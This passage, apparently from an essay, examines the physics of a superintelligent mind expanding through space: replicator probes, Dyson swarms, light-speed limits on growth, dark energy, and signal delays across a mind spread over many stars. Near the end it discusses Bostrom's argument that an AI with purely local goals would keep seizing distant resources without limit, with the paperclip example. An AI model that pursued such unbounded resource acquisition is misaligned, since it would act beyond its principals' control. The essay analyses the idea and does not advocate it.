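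They thought that ten times as much of this dust would make it hard to leave the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes ours. But by their own formula, even with that much dust, two or three launches would get one probe to a distance of 300 million light-years, far outside the Local Group. The most distant galaxies would need 700 trillion launches each.

The more serious problem is the probe's assumed frontal area of one square centimetre. A five-kilogram probe might fit within that by folding into a long needle, but the 15-tonne fusion probe, at the density of water, would have to be 150 kilometres long. If the fusion probe had a frontal area of one square metre and no extra shielding, about one in three would reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, and almost none would get a hundred times as far. A heavy probe could carry a better shield, but it would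 have to slow the shield down too, unless it dropped the shield before braking. The case for reaching nearby galaxies is therefore much stronger than the case for reaching billions of them.

The six-hour figure also describes how much energy the launches need, not how long they would take. To launch every fusion probe in six hours, the swarm would have to fire 70,000 a second. Even accelerating at a thousand times Earth's gravity, a launcher would need a track 41 times the distance from Earth to the Sun to bring one probe up to speed. Armstrong and Sandberg don't include the resources needed to build such launchers. A civilization that could take Mercury apart could perhaps build a few, but launching all the probes might then take centuries.

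The 31-year estimate for Mercury mostly reflects the assumption that turning raw material into working collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years. By the paper's figures, a collector provides enough energy in about three days to lift the material for another like it. If the processing took fifty years, the job would take two or three centuries.

### Whether the machines would work

Nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw rock. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) simulates a design with 19 small machines that sort, cut, copy and assemble blocks of eight types. It shows that the logic can be simple, but the machines start with ready-made blocks. A probe would have to make its own blocks, including whatever it uses for computer chips.

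*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that perfect replication isn't necessary. Probes could make some parts, repair or scavenge others, and carry spares for the rest. That would be enough to set up an outpost, but an expansion that relied on spares from home would end when they ran out. Growth could continue indefinitely only if the machines at each new base eventually became able to make every part.

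Another worry, which Ellery cites from Axel Kowald, is that copying errors would build up over the generations until the probes stopped working. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only two or three generations of interstellar travel, but a 30-gram replicator would still have to double about 82 times to turn half of Mercury into a swarm. If one new machine in a hundred had a flaw that it passed on, about two-thirds of the machines would be sound at the end, but if one in ten did, fewer than 2% would be. Ellery proposes error-correcting codes, like those that protect data today, and precise measurement of the finished parts. He also points out that probes keep spreading as long as they replicate faster than they fail.

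Carl Sagan and William Newman feared the opposite, that replicators would never stop and would consume the Galaxy within 150 generations. Ellery would prevent this by limiting how many generations each line of machines could produce. That limit must also be copied correctly each time. Error correction therefore matters to the civilization that sends the probes as well as to the probes, because a copy that loses its instructions might become a competitor.

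The Dyson swarm could fail too. In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki (2025) calculates that a full swarm with random orbits and no guidance would destroy itself in about a year. Each collision would create fragments that caused more collisions, until only dust was left. *Dust to Dust* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about an abandoned swarm. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) suggests stacking the orbits in parallel layers to reduce the risk, with light pressure helping to hold the collectors in place.

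None of this rules out a maintained swarm, and a launch programme wouldn't need a full one. In Lacki's formula, the average time before a collector is hit rises as the swarm gets thinner, and would be over 100 million years if the collectors covered a billionth of the sky around the Sun. At Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies, that much sunlight could launch more than 2,000 fusion probes a year.

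Dust is much thicker inside a galaxy than between galaxies. In *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) found that a craft moving at 20 percent of light speed could lose about half a millimetre of its surface to dust after passing through roughly a seventh of the gas and dust on the way to Alpha Centauri. The whole trip would therefore wear away three or four millimetres, which a shield could easily spare. Faster craft are harder to assess. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) says there is no theory of what happens when dust hits a solid target at such speeds, and suggests a thick shield at the front or a layer of ice that the craft keeps renewing. Armstrong and Sandberg allow that probes might have to start from bases outside the thickest part of the Milky Way.

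A probe also has to work after lying dormant for a very long time. According to *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (2017), aluminium side walls 0.15 millimetres thick would last about 100,000 years, long enough to reach thousands of nearby stars even at a few percent of light speed. Travel between galaxies takes millions or billions of years, and some of the fuel in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan wouldn't last that long. Their fusion reaction uses tritium, which has a half-life of 12 years. Helium-3 could replace it, since it is stable and gives about as much energy per kilogram. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so a fission probe travelling at half the speed of light would have almost no fuel left when it reached its farthest targets, 4 billion light-years away.

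The probe also could not stay dormant for the whole trip, because it would need working sensors and electronics to find its target and correct its course. Its makers would see a galaxy a billion light-years away as it was a billion years ago, and the probe would take more than a billion years to get there. No engineer has tested anything for even a millionth of that time, or about a thousand years.

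Braking without a rocket could save a great deal of fuel. Gros (2017), in *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails*, considered a superconducting loop whose magnetic field pushes against charged particles in space. To slow a craft from 10 percent of light speed on the way to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, the loop would need a radius of 1,600 kilometres. The whole craft would weigh 1,500 tonnes, and the trip would take 58 years. If the trip could take 100 years, the craft would need to weigh only 400 tonnes. A 1.5-tonne craft travelling to the star TRAPPIST-1 could brake from a third of one percent of light speed, but the trip would take 12,000 years.

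In Gros's examples, the sail slows the craft only to about 100 kilometres a second, and light or particles from the target star would have to provide the remaining braking. *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (2016) also finds that magnetic sails brake poorly at low speeds. They might therefore work best alongside a small rocket, which needs little fuel for the final braking.

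### What a nearly exhausted mind would have to hold back

One working replicator at one new star would be enough for a mind running short of resources to start again, so it wouldn't have to reach every galaxy. The table shows how long different power supplies would take to launch a single craft carrying the fuel to stop with Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket. The launcher again wastes half the energy. The middle column uses the 6 × 10¹⁵ watts that Damon Binder's solar fleet would get from covering all the land on Earth, and the last column assumes a swarm that converts a third of the Sun's light.

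| Craft | Years to Proxima Centauri | Humanity's present power | Solar panels on all of Earth's land | Dyson swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500-tonne replicator at 1% of light speed | 420 | 3 days | 14 minutes | 40 nanoseconds |
| 500-tonne replicator at 10% | 42 | 2.5 years | 3 days | 12 microseconds |
| 30-gram replicator at 80% | 5 | 3 years | 3.5 days | 14 microseconds |
| 500-tonne replicator at 80% | 5 | 50 million years | 160,000 years | 4 minutes |

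The 30-gram replicator travels in a 15-tonne probe. Launching it would take only fourteen microseconds of the Sun's output, but the probe's kinetic energy alone is about 900 exajoules, more than humanity now uses in a year. A civilization living on one planet could well find that too much energy to use on a launch. If the replicator were heavy and the speed high, a launch would be hopeless with a planet's energy supply but still quite easy with a star's.

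A slow craft needs little enough energy that it could be launched from almost anywhere. At 1 percent of light speed, a 500-tonne craft has a kinetic energy of just over 2 exajoules, and the fuel for braking adds only 13 percent. Kipping thinks humans could plausibly reach ten times that speed in a few decades, citing Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal for tiny laser-driven craft. Those would be much lighter than a replicator, and stopping at the target is a separate problem. The slow craft would take more than 400 years to reach the nearest star, but the delay might not matter to a mind that could switch itself off for the journey.

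At that speed the craft wouldn't need a launcher. A fusion rocket as good as the one in the plan could accelerate and stop it with about 134 tonnes of fuel. With exhaust five times slower, it would need roughly 1,100 tonnes. So a mind that had used up its entire star could still leave if it had kept one working replicator, a rocket and that much fuel.

A mind confined to a planet could therefore plausibly be trapped. It might use up its fuel or lose its industry before it learned to build a working replicator, and then lack the machines or spare energy to develop one. A mind that controlled a star would have to fail in some other way. It might lose its swarm to collisions without having kept a factory elsewhere, or be unable to stop its members from using all its power. It could also discover that reliable replication between stars is impossible, in which case saving more energy wouldn't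 help.

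## Why the speed of light ends exponential growth but not expansion

A mind that reached other stars could keep acquiring new ones for billions of years. But it could not keep doubling its resources at regular intervals for nearly that long, because its frontier would soon have to move faster than light.

### The limit on the growth rate

Suppose that a mind uses every star within a distance R of its home, and that each cubic light-year contains n stars on average. The total number of stars is

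N = (4/3)πnR³

The growth rate is the number of stars gained each year divided by the number the mind already has:

(dN/dt)/N = 3(dR/dt)/R

The frontier cannot move outward faster than the speed of light, c, so the growth rate cannot exceed 3c/R, where R is the distance to the frontier. Since c is one light-year per year, growth of 15 percent a year has to slow by the time the frontier is 20 light-years away, growth of 3 percent by 100 light-years, and growth of 1 percent by 300.

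Once the sphere is wider than the Milky Way's disc is thick, roughly 1,000 light-years, the frontier reaches new stars only along the plane of the disc, so N rises as R² and the limit falls to about 2c/R. The table is calculated for a frontier moving at the speed of light and one star per 250 cubic light-years throughout the disc, the density near the Sun.

| Distance to frontier (light-years) | Stars inside | Highest growth rate per year | Years to double | New stars per year |
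|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 130 | 15% | 5 | 20 |
| 100 | 17,000 | 3% | 26 | 500 |
| 300 | 450,000 | 1% | 78 | 4,500 |
| 1,000 | 12 million | 0.2% | 380 | 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.02% | 4,100 | 250,000 |

Each doubling takes longer than the one before, but the mind gains more stars each year than it did the year before. By the last row, an economist would consider its growth rate stagnant, even though it would be taking over a new star every two minutes.

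A real frontier would move slower than light. At speed v, the limit on growth at radius R is 3v/R, so at a tenth of the speed of light, 15 percent growth would have to end 2 light-years from the Sun, before the first craft had reached any star. The formula also ignores construction time. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, machines take 31 years to turn Mercury into a swarm of collectors, while an economy growing at 15 percent a year would become 100 times larger in that time. A mind used to such growth would probably notice the slowdown as soon as it ran short of local resources.

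The limit applies to matter and starlight, so a mind could grow faster for a while by getting more out of what it had. It could improve its computers, or mine its stars and use the fuel faster than the stars do. Raising the power from each star a millionfold would allow 20 more doublings, which would take 92 years at 15 percent growth. But computers have physical limits, and a star like the Sun would last at most 15 million years at that power.

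New stars also become available only at the edge of the settled region. A settlement near the middle is surrounded by others, so it gains new resources only if someone ships them back from the frontier. Most settled systems would therefore have stopped growing long ago, even if the civilization were expanding at the speed of light.

### Von Hoerner's dates and the "light cage"

Sebastian von Hoerner made this argument in 1975 about people instead of energy. World population was growing by about 2 percent a year. He calculated that if settlers kept filling new planets at that rate, their frontier would have to reach the speed of light around the year 2500, about 50 parsecs (160 light-years) from Earth. The formula above gives almost the same distance, 150 light-years. Colin McInnes wrote about this "light cage" in 2002. The name is slightly misleading, since the limit moves outward at the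 speed of light and confines only a population that keeps growing at a constant rate.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, repeated von Hoerner's calculations with newer data. Because population growth had slowed to about 1 percent a year, they found that humanity would reach the limit later, between 2900 and 3400, and farther out, at 70 to 100 parsecs. By then, humanity might occupy around 100,000 planets. They also ran the calculation from forecasts of the population in 2100. Under most of the plausible ones, humanity would reach the limit in about 10,000 years, and a population that stopped growing would never reach it.

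Von Hoerner also expected population growth to reach a finite-time singularity in 2026. That year is almost over, and the world has about a third of the 25 billion people that his trend implied for 2018. Mullan and Haqq-Misra moved his date for using the Sun's whole output from 2420 to 3140, because they replaced his 7 percent growth in energy use with the 2.6 percent they found in the data since 1850.

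The 1975 and 2018 results use the same physics and mathematics and differ only because of their growth rates. Von Hoerner had measured his during an unusual boom. The distance 3c/r, where r is the growth rate, is as certain as the speed of light, but any date for reaching it depends on a guess about centuries of future growth.

### AI and the approach to the limit

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply the same reasoning to the energy that AI uses. If demand grows at a constant rate r, the time until it reaches a given limit is

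t = k/r

For a limit on power, such as the Sun's output, k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which demand must grow to reach it. The calculation starts from world energy demand of 633 exajoules a year and covers five limits. The dates below follow from each limit's value of k, counting from 2024.

| Limit | k | Years at 1% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand equals all the sunlight reaching Earth | 9.1 | 910 (year 2930) | 61 (2085) |
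| Waste heat brings Earth to 100 °C | 10.0 | 1,000 (3020) | 67 (2090) |
| Earth's fuel runs out, including deuterium for fusion | 19.3 at 1%, 22.0 at 15% | 1,930 (3950) | 147 (2170) |
| Demand equals the Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 3,060 (5080) | 204 (2230) |
| Frontier reaches the speed of light | 43.6 at 1%, 35.5 at 15% | 4,360 (6380) | 237 (2260) |

Under exponential growth, the time a supply lasts increases only with the logarithm of its size, so even enormous supplies run out quickly. The Sun emits about 2 billion times as much light as Earth receives, but at 15 percent annual growth, energy use would rise from the smaller amount to the larger in only 143 years. The deuterium in the oceans holds more than 20 million times the energy of all the coal, oil, gas and uranium, yet it would also run out within two centuries.

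Nachtrieb and Smith call the last row the Asimov limit, after a story by Isaac Asimov. Faster growth gives a smaller k in that row because the frontier reaches light speed closer to home, when it encloses fewer stars. At that point, a civilization growing at 1 percent would be using about 440,000 times the Sun's output, and one growing at 15 percent would be using about 130 times.

The paper's discussion rounds this k up to 50 and connects it with a galactic, Type III civilization, although the values in its table are between 35.5 and 43.6. The rounding moves the date at 15 percent growth from about 2260 to about 2360. It also obscures how small the civilization would be when it reached the light-speed limit. Using the light of the whole galaxy would take a k of about 56, so a civilization growing at 15 percent would reach the limit with about a hundred stars, far short of Type III. The speed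 of light would then only slow its growth, though the paper says it would halt expansion. A century after reaching the limit, a civilization whose frontier moved at light speed would have more than 200 times as many stars.

The 15 percent rate is less reliable than the physics. It comes from about five years of growth in data centres' electricity use, but the calculation applies it to all of humanity's energy use from the start. Data centres used about 1.5 exajoules in 2024. Growing at 15 percent a year, their use would take 40 years to match today's total energy demand, so every date in the last column should be about 40 years later, even if the trend never weakened.

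Nachtrieb and Smith assume constant growth, though they list several things that might slow it, such as higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware, a shift from training AI models to running them, and a shortage of human-written text to train on. Heat would become a problem long before fuel ran out. In their simulation, fusion on Earth meets demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200, but they calculate that the oceans would reach boiling point about a century earlier. Warming would endanger people even sooner. Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that waste heat would warm the planet by 12 °C, perhaps the most people could survive, if power use reached about 1,100 times today's level. At 15 percent growth, that would take less than 50 years. Any civilization growing that fast would have to move its industry off Earth within a human lifetime.

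### The affectable universe

Growth would become even less regular beyond the Milky Way. A frontier moving at light speed would cross the rest of the galaxy in about 75,000 years, then reach little except small satellite galaxies before Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Matter is spread fairly evenly only over distances of 300 million light-years or more. At that scale the 3c/R rule applies again and limits growth to one millionth of one percent a year.

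Eventually the frontier would run out of galaxies that it could reach. Cosmologists describe the expansion of space with a scale factor, a(t), which equals 1 today and 2 when the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. Light crossing an expanding universe makes less and less progress towards its target, so the farthest it can get, measured in today's distances, is

D = c ∫ dt/a(t)

with the integral running from now into the infinite future. If a(t) grows exponentially, as the standard theory predicts for the far future, the integral converges and D is finite. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light-years. That is the radius of the affectable universe, a term he coined. The region contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 percent of those that telescopes could in principle observe today.

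Armstrong and Sandberg counted only 4.13 billion galaxies within range of their fastest probes. They assumed fewer galaxies per unit of volume, and their coasting probes gradually slow down. If a craft kept a constant speed, the distance it could reach would be proportional to that speed, and the number of galaxies to the speed cubed. At 10 percent of light speed, it could reach one in a thousand of the galaxies that light can, or about 20 million. Below about 0.2 percent of light speed, it might not escape the Milky Way's gravity.

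The affectable universe shrinks by about one light-year in radius every year. The fraction lost each year is again 3c/R, which for R = 16.5 billion light-years is about one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies. Ord points out that if a year's delay made the spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster, the extra speed would make up for the loss. Waiting 10 million years would put 0.2 percent of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years would put roughly 20 percent out of reach.

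After about 150 billion years, light leaving our Local Group of galaxies could no longer reach any other group. The Local Group's 55 or so galaxies would stay within reach of one another because gravity holds them together. Ord divides the history of the universe at this point into an era of connection and an era of isolation. Travellers who left now at light speed would reach half of the affectable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 percent within 100 billion, while many stars were still shining.

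### What fading dark energy would change

The edge of the affectable universe depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion. The standard theory treats dark energy's density as constant, which means that w, its pressure divided by its energy density, is −1. If w stayed between −1 and −1/3, expansion would still accelerate and the affectable universe would still have an edge. If w stayed above −1/3, expansion would slow down and the edge would disappear. If w stayed below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving any civilization with less time.

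In March 2025 the team behind DESI, an instrument mapping almost 50 million galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. Cosmologists disagree about the result. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) interviewed Catherine Heymans, who is convinced by it, and George Efstathiou, who is not. The team estimated a 1 in 50,000 chance that the result was a fluke, and Efstathiou responded that he was even more confident that the team was wrong.

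Most analyses test for weakening with a simple formula:

w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)

Here w₀ is the present value of w, and w_a describes how w has changed. Constant dark energy has w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined observations of 2,884 exploding stars with maps of galaxies and the afterglow of the Big Bang, and found w₀ = −0.86 and w_a = −0.60. This result is 3.3 standard deviations (σ) from constant dark energy. Chance would produce a difference that large about once in a thousand tries, but physicists usually want 5σ before they announce a discovery. A second statistical test, which penalizes theories for extra adjustable numbers, only weakly favored changing dark energy.

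The evidence that dark energy changes over time has weakened somewhat. One set of supernovae, combined with DESI's data, had given 4.2σ, but this fell to about 3.2σ after astronomers improved the calibration and the correction for dust. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), using South Pole Telescope measurements, reports that two of the three main supernova collections now give less than 3σ. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full Dark Energy Survey data give 2.2σ alone and 3.0σ when combined with other observations.

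The direction of the result has been more stable than its strength. Abbott and colleagues left out each type of data in turn, and the best fit always had dark energy weakening today. *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026) finds the same pattern with a different telescope, but it also uses the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae, so the two results are not fully independent. *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025) judged the evidence mild to moderate and well short of what is needed to reject the standard theory, which still seems fair.

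If the best fit of Camilleri and colleagues held in the future, w would keep rising as space expanded. Acceleration would end in about 10 billion years, when distances between galaxies were 1.8 times what they are today. Dark energy would then thin out until matter dominated, and a(t) would grow roughly as t^(2/3). The integral for D would diverge, so light leaving here could eventually reach any galaxy.

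The evidence for this extrapolation is much weaker than the evidence that dark energy has changed. The formula is a straight line that cosmologists chose for convenience, and it can be fitted only to data about the past. Its best fits also put w below −1 in the past, which the simplest theories of changing dark energy cannot produce. *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?* (2025) goes further and projects that the expansion will eventually stop. A collapse, the "Big Crunch" that Schilling calls a remote possibility, would require something more, such as dark energy that began to pull instead of push.

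An unlimited affectable universe would not restore exponential growth, because the growth rate would still be limited to 3c/R. It might not provide unlimited resources either. Ord notes that an expanding civilization would eventually meet other civilizations with their own claims, and that most matter may decay before anyone arrives to use it. Continued acceleration of cosmic expansion rules out Freeman Dyson's scheme for thinking forever on a finite store of energy, but an unlimited affectable universe could make it viable again.

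### When there really is nowhere further to go

In the "Limited Resources Argument" of *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Frank Tipler describes intelligent life that never stops expanding and eventually takes apart planets and stars for their energy. No galactic government could restrain it, because orders would travel too slowly. The speed of light also limits how fast life can use up its resources. It would need at least 100,000 years to consume the galaxy and at least 60 million to consume the Virgo cluster of galaxies. If the universe's expansion kept accelerating, life could never consume anything more than about 10 billion light-years away, and it would die once it had used everything within reach.

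Tipler concluded that intelligent life must be rare, since many civilizations would exhaust the universe sooner than one. His conclusion depends on his belief that the laws of physics require life to survive until the end of time. He thought life could survive in a collapsing universe because the collapse would supply unlimited energy. Present evidence doesn't support a collapse, and even the fits in which dark energy fades don't predict one. Without the belief that life must survive, it follows only that a crowded universe would run down faster.

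The speed of light also gives less protection than he suggests. It stops a civilization from reaching distant galaxies too soon, but it doesn't stop a mind from wasting the resources it already has. If every settled star were used up in 15 million years, the home system would go dark when the frontier was only 15 million light-years away and nearly all of the affectable universe was still untouched. The minds near home would have run out of resources, while their descendants at the frontier would still have plenty.

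Eventually, intelligence will probably have nowhere further to go. In the era of isolation, a mind could not leave its group of galaxies however much energy it saved, and the matter it had there would have to last. It could prepare by settling beforehand in a rich cluster such as Virgo, which has around 1,000 galaxies, compared with the Local Group's 55. Ord puts a generous upper limit of 2 billion galaxies on what anyone could gather in one place, since matter from more than halfway to the edge of the reachable universe could never be brought back. About 98 percent of all matter may be unusable because it is either dark matter or gas spread thinly between the galaxies.

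A mind that had exhausted one star system could still expand if it had kept enough energy for a launch. Growing from today's energy use to the Sun's full output takes 44 doublings, and another 66 would reach the output of every star in the affectable universe, which Ord puts at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Because the mind could not spread faster than light, those later doublings would take longer and longer, and steady exponential growth would end within a few dozen to a few hundred light-years of home. But the mind could wait 100 million years before leaving and still reach 98 percent of the galaxies it could have reached by leaving at once.

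## Whether distant territory is worth anything to the mind that sends for it

A mind that could easily leave home might still never go if it had no use for anything so far away. Messages and goods would take years to come back from the nearest star and could never come back from most galaxies. Delay is already a problem for a mind much smaller than a star system, because its parts have to wait for signals from each other.

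### How delay limits the size of a mind

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures this wait with a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time)

The cycle time is how long one basic step of thinking takes, so S is the number of steps one part could take while a signal crosses the whole mind. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its nerves carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second per step. That makes S about 1, so no part of the brain gets far ahead of the others.

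Light travels 3 million times faster than a nerve signal, so a mind that used light to carry its signals could be much larger than a brain. Sandberg calculates that a mind thinking at human speed could be 30,000 kilometres across, more than twice the width of Earth, before delays began to slow it down. If it thought k times faster, the limit would fall to 30,000/k kilometres, or 30 metres at a million times human speed.

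The table compares some larger distances with the 10 centimetres that light travels in one cycle of a processor running at 3 billion cycles a second. Real signals take less direct routes. According to *Limitations of performance of Exascale Applications and supercomputers they are running on* (2018), they already cannot cross a chip in one cycle and may need several hundred cycles to cross a stadium-sized supercomputer.

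| Distance | Time for light to cross | Processor cycles | Time felt at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's diameter | 0.04 seconds | 130 million | 12 hours |
| Dyson swarm as wide as Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 3 trillion | 32 years |
| The Sun to Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ × 3 | 4.2 million years |

The last row comes to about 4 × 10¹⁷ cycles, and a reply would take as long again.

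In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, the engineer Keith Henson concluded from delays like these that nobody would surround a star with computers. He expected people who copied their minds into machines to keep speeding up, because thinking faster than your neighbours is an advantage. At a million times human speed, a community would have to fit within 300 metres for its members to get replies within two subjective seconds. Henson imagined 28 million minds, each in a 10-centimetre cube, covering a sphere of that width in the deep ocean, where water could cool them. Each further tenfold increase in speed would shrink the sphere's surface a hundredfold, so at 100 million times human speed it would hold only 2,800 minds.

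He greatly overestimates the wait for a reply from the far side of Earth's orbit, putting it at 2,169 subjective years, and doubts that a single state could tolerate it. Light makes that round trip in 33 minutes, which would feel like 63 years. A society whose members lived for millions of subjective years might tolerate that wait, and some of them could choose to run more slowly. He is right, though, that a reply from 10 light-years away would seem to take 20 million years.

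Sendall (2025), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, derives a similar limit from theories of consciousness. Several of them treat a mind as unified only if its parts can affect each other, and be affected in return, within a short window. If that window is 100 to 500 milliseconds, the parts could be at most 75,000 kilometres apart, the farthest a signal could travel and return in 500 milliseconds. Theories that don't require such fast feedback don't imply this limit.

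### One mind or many

The human brain copes with its own slowness by dividing the work. As Sandberg describes it, low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower high-level systems step in when needed. The conscious mind feels unified even though it learns of many actions several hundred milliseconds late. A larger mind could add more levels, with the highest level being the slowest.

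Sandberg sketches two machines that show the trade-off between power and delay. Zeus is a "Jupiter brain", a planet-sized computer made of a nearly solid ball of diamond-like carbon 18,000 kilometres wide. Its processors sit in a surface layer about 1.35 kilometres thick, and connections fill the interior. Light travels from its centre to its surface in 0.03 seconds. Uranos is a Dyson swarm, and signals between its distant parts take an average of 11 minutes. But Zeus runs at 4 K and can radiate very little heat, so Uranos can erase far more bits each second. Sandberg puts the ratio at 10²², though his totals for the two machines give about 3 × 10¹³.

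*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion of even larger minds, built around the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. The participants thought delay might matter more than power in determining whether a swarm was one intelligence or a loose federation. They suggested that a large mind would need several "rates of cognition", with fast local processes doing most of the computation and slow global ones gradually setting their goals. Such a mind might have no maximum size, but it would have to keep the same purpose for the tens of thousands of years it took to build.

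The top level of a mind that spans stars is almost useless for making decisions. Suppose a moment of unified thought takes a tenth of a second in a human, and takes as long as a signal needs to cross the whole mind in one that stretches from the Sun to Proxima Centauri. In a billion years, that mind would have as many unified moments as a human has in nine months. Its parts would meanwhile make nearly all their decisions alone. A colony that asked home for advice on an urgent problem would wait more than eight years for a reply, so it would have to act without one, even if the whole could still be called one mind.

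An intelligence that spreads between the stars therefore becomes many minds descended from one. If they started as exact copies, they could cooperate for a while without messages, since each could predict the others by asking what it would do in their place. Those predictions would get worse as the copies had different experiences.

Tim Freeman, a reader of Henson's article, accepted that organized communities of fast minds might be small, but pointed out that intelligence could still expand because growth doesn't require organization. He argued that if each community produces more than one offshoot that also wants offshoots, computers will still fill the universe. He expected the result to be "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms".

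### Contact across an expanding civilization

Between galaxies, the expansion of space can end contact completely. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out where this happens by treating distance as a budget. The budget, R_max, is the radius of the affectable universe, which Olson puts at 16.6 billion light-years. A probe that travels a distance R at a fraction v of light speed uses up R/v of it, because light could have gone that far in the same time. Each message between the new colony and home then uses up another R. If exactly n messages exhaust the budget,

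R_n/v + nR_n = R_max, so R_n = vR_max/(1 + vn)

R₀ is the farthest the probes can settle. R₁ is the farthest from which a new colony can send a message home, and R₂ is the farthest from which it can also receive a reply. Since volume grows as the cube of distance, the share of the final civilization inside R₁ is 1/(1 + v)³, where v is the probes' speed as a fraction of light speed. Most of the civilization can never signal home if the probes travel faster than about 26 percent of light speed, and the share that can't rises to about seven-eighths near light speed.

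The table applies the formula to the 20 billion or so galaxies in the affectable universe.

| Expansion speed | Galaxies settled | Galaxies that can signal home | Share that never can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 20 million | 15 million | 25% |
| 26% | 350 million | 180 million | 50% |
| 50% | 2.5 billion | 740 million | 70% |
| 80% | 10 billion | 1.8 billion | 83% |
| 99% | 19 billion | 2.5 billion | 87% |

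Faster expansion leaves a larger share out of contact but also brings more galaxies into contact. The third column overstates contact, because a message from a colony right at R₁ would take an infinite time to arrive.

Contact with nearby galaxies could last much longer. NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside our Local Group, is about 6 million light-years away. Olson calculates that about 2,770 one-way messages, or about 1,385 questions with answers, could pass between it and the Milky Way before the expansion of space cut them off. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, the total would be about 70 messages. Contact within the Local Group could continue indefinitely. All these limits assume constant dark energy.

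### What a mind with local goals would gain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that even a mind that cared only about its home planet would want the resources of other galaxies. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Olson quotes, he suggests that it could use them to calculate better ways of running the planet and to build stronger defences around it. Each addition might help only slightly, but acquiring more would keep getting easier, so the mind might never stop. Bostrom has also imagined a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could keep collecting resources to recheck the count.

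If the mind wants distant territory for computing, the territory's value depends on how long the mind can wait for results. *Dark matter and ET* (Hanson, 2005) quotes an email exchange in which Dan Clemmensen argued that a superintelligence might learn more by adding an asteroid's worth of computers to itself than by sending them to a star 4 light-years away. The colony would tell it nothing new for at least eight years, and the news would be out of date when it arrived. Hanson replied that this assumes the mind wants a colony only for its computing.

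Even on that assumption, Clemmensen's argument works only for short problems. Suppose a probe travels at 10 percent of light speed to Alpha Centauri A, a star slightly brighter than the Sun and 4.4 light-years away. It arrives after 44 years, spends 31 more building a swarm, and sends back its results. If a problem divides neatly in two and would take more than about 80 years to solve at the home star alone, the mind will finish it sooner with the colony's help.

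Olson accepts Bostrom's reasoning up to R₁ but points out that the gain beyond it is zero. A colony beyond R₁ can't send an answer home. It can't help with defence either, because by the time it is settled, an attacker setting out from the same place could no longer reach home. A mind with purely local goals would therefore stop at R₁, and up to seven-eighths of the territory within its reach would be worthless to it.

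Bringing back matter is even harder. Dan Hooper proposed in *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018) that a civilization could move stars towards home before cosmic expansion carried them away. If the stars travelled at up to 10 percent of light speed, the Local Group could have several thousand times as much starlight 30 billion years from now as it would otherwise. *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) objects that nobody knows how to move stars, and that stars like the Sun burn out after about 10 billion years. It recommends moving the civilization to a rich cluster of galaxies, where gravity has already gathered stars of every mass. That seems easier, but a mind attached to one particular planet would get little from it.

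Other goals don't depend on anything coming back. If a mind wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are, a galaxy it will never hear from counts as much as its own. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković make the same distinction in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017). A civilization that values staying connected gains little by expanding beyond the largest cluster that gravity will hold together, while one that doesn't can keep gaining from regions that lose touch with each other. Olson compares distant colonies to great-great-grandchildren, who will never support us in old age but whose lives may still matter to us.

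### Reasons to stay at home

A mind might simply have enough. But having enough is different from getting less and less out of each addition. Suppose a mind values resources by their logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same to it however much it already has. If it gives up a billionth of its star's output for a chance p of gaining a second star, the launch is worthwhile when

p × ln 2 > 10⁻⁹

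or when the chance of success is better than about 1.4 in a billion. Diminishing returns of this kind would hardly ever keep a mind at home. Either its returns would have to stop completely or the launch would have to cost it something besides energy.

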